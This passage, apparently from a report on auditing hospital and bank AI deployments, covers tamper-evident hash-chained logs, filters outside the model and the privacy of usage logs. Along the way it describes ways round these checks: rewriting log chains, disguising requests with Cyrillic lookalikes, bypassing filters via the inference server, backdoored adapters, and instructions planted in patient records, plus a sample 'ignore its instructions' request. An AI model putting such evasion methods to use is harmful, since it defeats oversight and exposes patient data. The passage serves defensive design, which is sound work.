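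*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds a number that stands for the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. If the chain starts at 50 and the first entry is 12, the first hash is 62, because 3 × 50 + 12 = 162.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after deleting entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First adapter installed | 12 | 62 | 62 |
| 2. Second adapter loaded | 45 | 31 | (deleted) |
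| 3. Server restarted | 30 | 23 | 16 |
| 4. System prompt edited | 8 | 77 | 56 |

If the administrator deletes only the second line, the third still has the hash 23. A checking program calculates 3 × 62 + 30 = 216, gets 16, and reports a break. But an administrator who can edit the whole log can also replace 23 with 16 and 77 with 56, so that the program finds no break.

The bank can detect this only if it has stored the latest hash, 77, somewhere the administrator can't change it, such as a server run by the security team or storage that accepts new data but doesn't let anyone overwrite it. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log, which would leave a valid chain that stops too early. If the log server sends out its latest hash every minute, the administrator has at most about a minute to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

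The toy function is easy to cheat because changing the last entry's number from 8 to 29 brings the final hash back to 77. With SHA-256, finding a replacement entry that produces the right hash is practically impossible.

A broken chain shows that entries are missing but can't restore them, so the bank should send the entries themselves to the outside server as well. The chain also can't detect an event that nobody logged. For example, an administrator might switch logging off, load an adapter, and switch logging on again. A routine entry every minute would reveal the gap, but not what happened during it.

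### Filters outside the model

The record above includes filter results because a filter can block a request or reply that a log would only record. Goh and colleagues propose four layers for hospitals:

1. Software confirms the user's identity and limits how many requests each user can send.
2. A filter screens the request for known attack patterns.
3. If the model's reply contains a tool call, another program checks that the action is within the model's permissions.
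4. A clinician or administrator approves any high-impact action, such as changing a patient's record.

These layers remain in place when an engineer removes the model's refusals. For example, a user might tell the model to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. Even if the second layer misses the request and the altered model tries to comply, the third can block the search.

Screening text is less dependable than checking permissions. Goh and colleagues give the example of a question about the lethal dose of aspirin in which Cyrillic letters replace similar-looking Latin ones. A filter can convert such letters before it reads the text, but users can find other disguises. False statements that look ordinary are also hard to filter. A reply that gives the maximum dose of paracetamol as twice the correct figure would pass unless the filter checked the number against a reference.

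If a filter is part of the chat application, a server administrator can bypass it by sending requests directly to the inference server. This often bypasses the usage log too, because the chat application may also write that log. To prevent this, the inference server should accept only requests that carry the filter's credential, and a team other than the server administrators' should control that credential.

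Comparing the filter's request total with the inference server's can reveal requests that bypassed the filter. If the filter handled 9,400 requests in a day and the inference server processed 9,650, then 250 did not pass through the filter. They may be harmless automated tests, but someone should check. The comparison doesn't require names or conversations, though an administrator who controls the inference server could falsify its total.

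### What logs reveal about patients and staff

A usage log brings together information that the organization otherwise keeps apart. A nurse may have access to only one ward's records, while anyone who can read the log sees questions about every ward. Nowak and colleagues point out that chat histories, prompts and server logs need their own access controls, retention policies and oversight. At 648,000 requests a day, a log that kept full text for six months would hold about 117 million requests. Bonn's 30-day limit on chats would reduce that to about 19 million.

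The 30-day limit does not necessarily conflict with the AI Act, even for a high-risk system. The Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs, and data protection law still applies to personal data in AI systems, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hospital could probably delete the text after 30 days and keep the rest of each record for six months, although the Commission's planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements could rule this out.

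The hash chain should include only a hash of each conversation, with the text stored elsewhere, because deleting text on schedule would break a chain that contained it. Even a hash can reveal a short question, because someone could hash "Does [name] have HIV?" for every patient and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the hospital deletes the number along with the text.

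Logs also expose staff to monitoring, since they show when people work, how fast they decide and what they had to ask. A resident who expects the head of department to read their basic questions may turn to a private chatbot, which the hospital can't log. Bonn's works council ruled out such monitoring. The AI Act's protection is weaker, because Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their consent.

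Advice on insider threats, by contrast, tends to favor closer monitoring. Delaney and colleagues want AI companies to report whether they log all interactions with their internal models and whether they search the logs for unusual patterns. They accept that employment and privacy law may limit the statistics a company can share about staff it has flagged. Their advice is for developers of the most advanced models, whose misuse could be catastrophic, so a hospital has less justification for watching its staff so closely.

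Totals for the whole service are less intrusive. Nowak and colleagues could report, without identifying any radiologist, that the pilot's busiest hour had 40 requests. One person sending hundreds of records would have stood out in the total for a pilot that small, but could easily go unnoticed in a service open to 10,000 employees.

### Full change logs and restricted conversations

A sensible compromise is to log every change in full, keep a record of each reply without its text, and restrict access to the conversations. The change log covers a few engineers and administrators working on a shared system, so a works council has less reason to object. The log should identify training data by hash so that it doesn't contain patients' letters. Opening a conversation could require two people, such as the data protection officer and a staff representative, and the change log should record each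 time one is opened.

The table shows what each kind of record could reveal about several insider acts.

| Insider act | Change log | Reply records without text | Conversation text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading an unapproved adapter | The load and the account | An unfamiliar hash | Possibly odd answers |
| Editing the system prompt for one night | Both edits | A different prompt hash | Possibly odd answers |
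| Hiding a backdoor in an approved adapter | An apparently normal update | Which replies used the adapter | The bad answers, if a reader recognizes them |
| Using the model to write misleading letters to customers | Nothing | At most, unusually heavy use | The letters |
| Planting instructions in a patient's record | Nothing | Which replies used the record | The instructions and their effect |
| Steering the model from a modified server | The software change, if the server logged it | Possibly an unfamiliar software hash | Possibly a pattern of odd answers |
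| Running a private model on a laptop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The compromise works well against unauthorized changes but poorly against misuse of an unchanged model. A loan officer who has the assistant write misleading letters to elderly customers leaves nothing in the change log. Reviewers could read a random 1 percent of conversations with the names removed, but if the officer had 20 such conversations, there would be only an 18 percent chance of sampling any of them. An automatic alert for unusually heavy use would catch some cases, and the system could hide the person's name until both keyholders agreed to reveal it. Even with names hidden, the alert would probably require a new agreement with the works council at Bonn, because it counts each employee's requests.

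An organization may discover a backdoor in an adapter months after approving it for use, when the early conversations have already been deleted. It could tell from the remaining records which replies came from that adapter, but not which conversations contained the trigger or bad advice. A hospital would then have to check patients' files, where doctors may have copied the advice. It can save some evidence by suspending deletion as soon as anyone reports a suspicious answer, but this preserves only the last 30 days of conversations.
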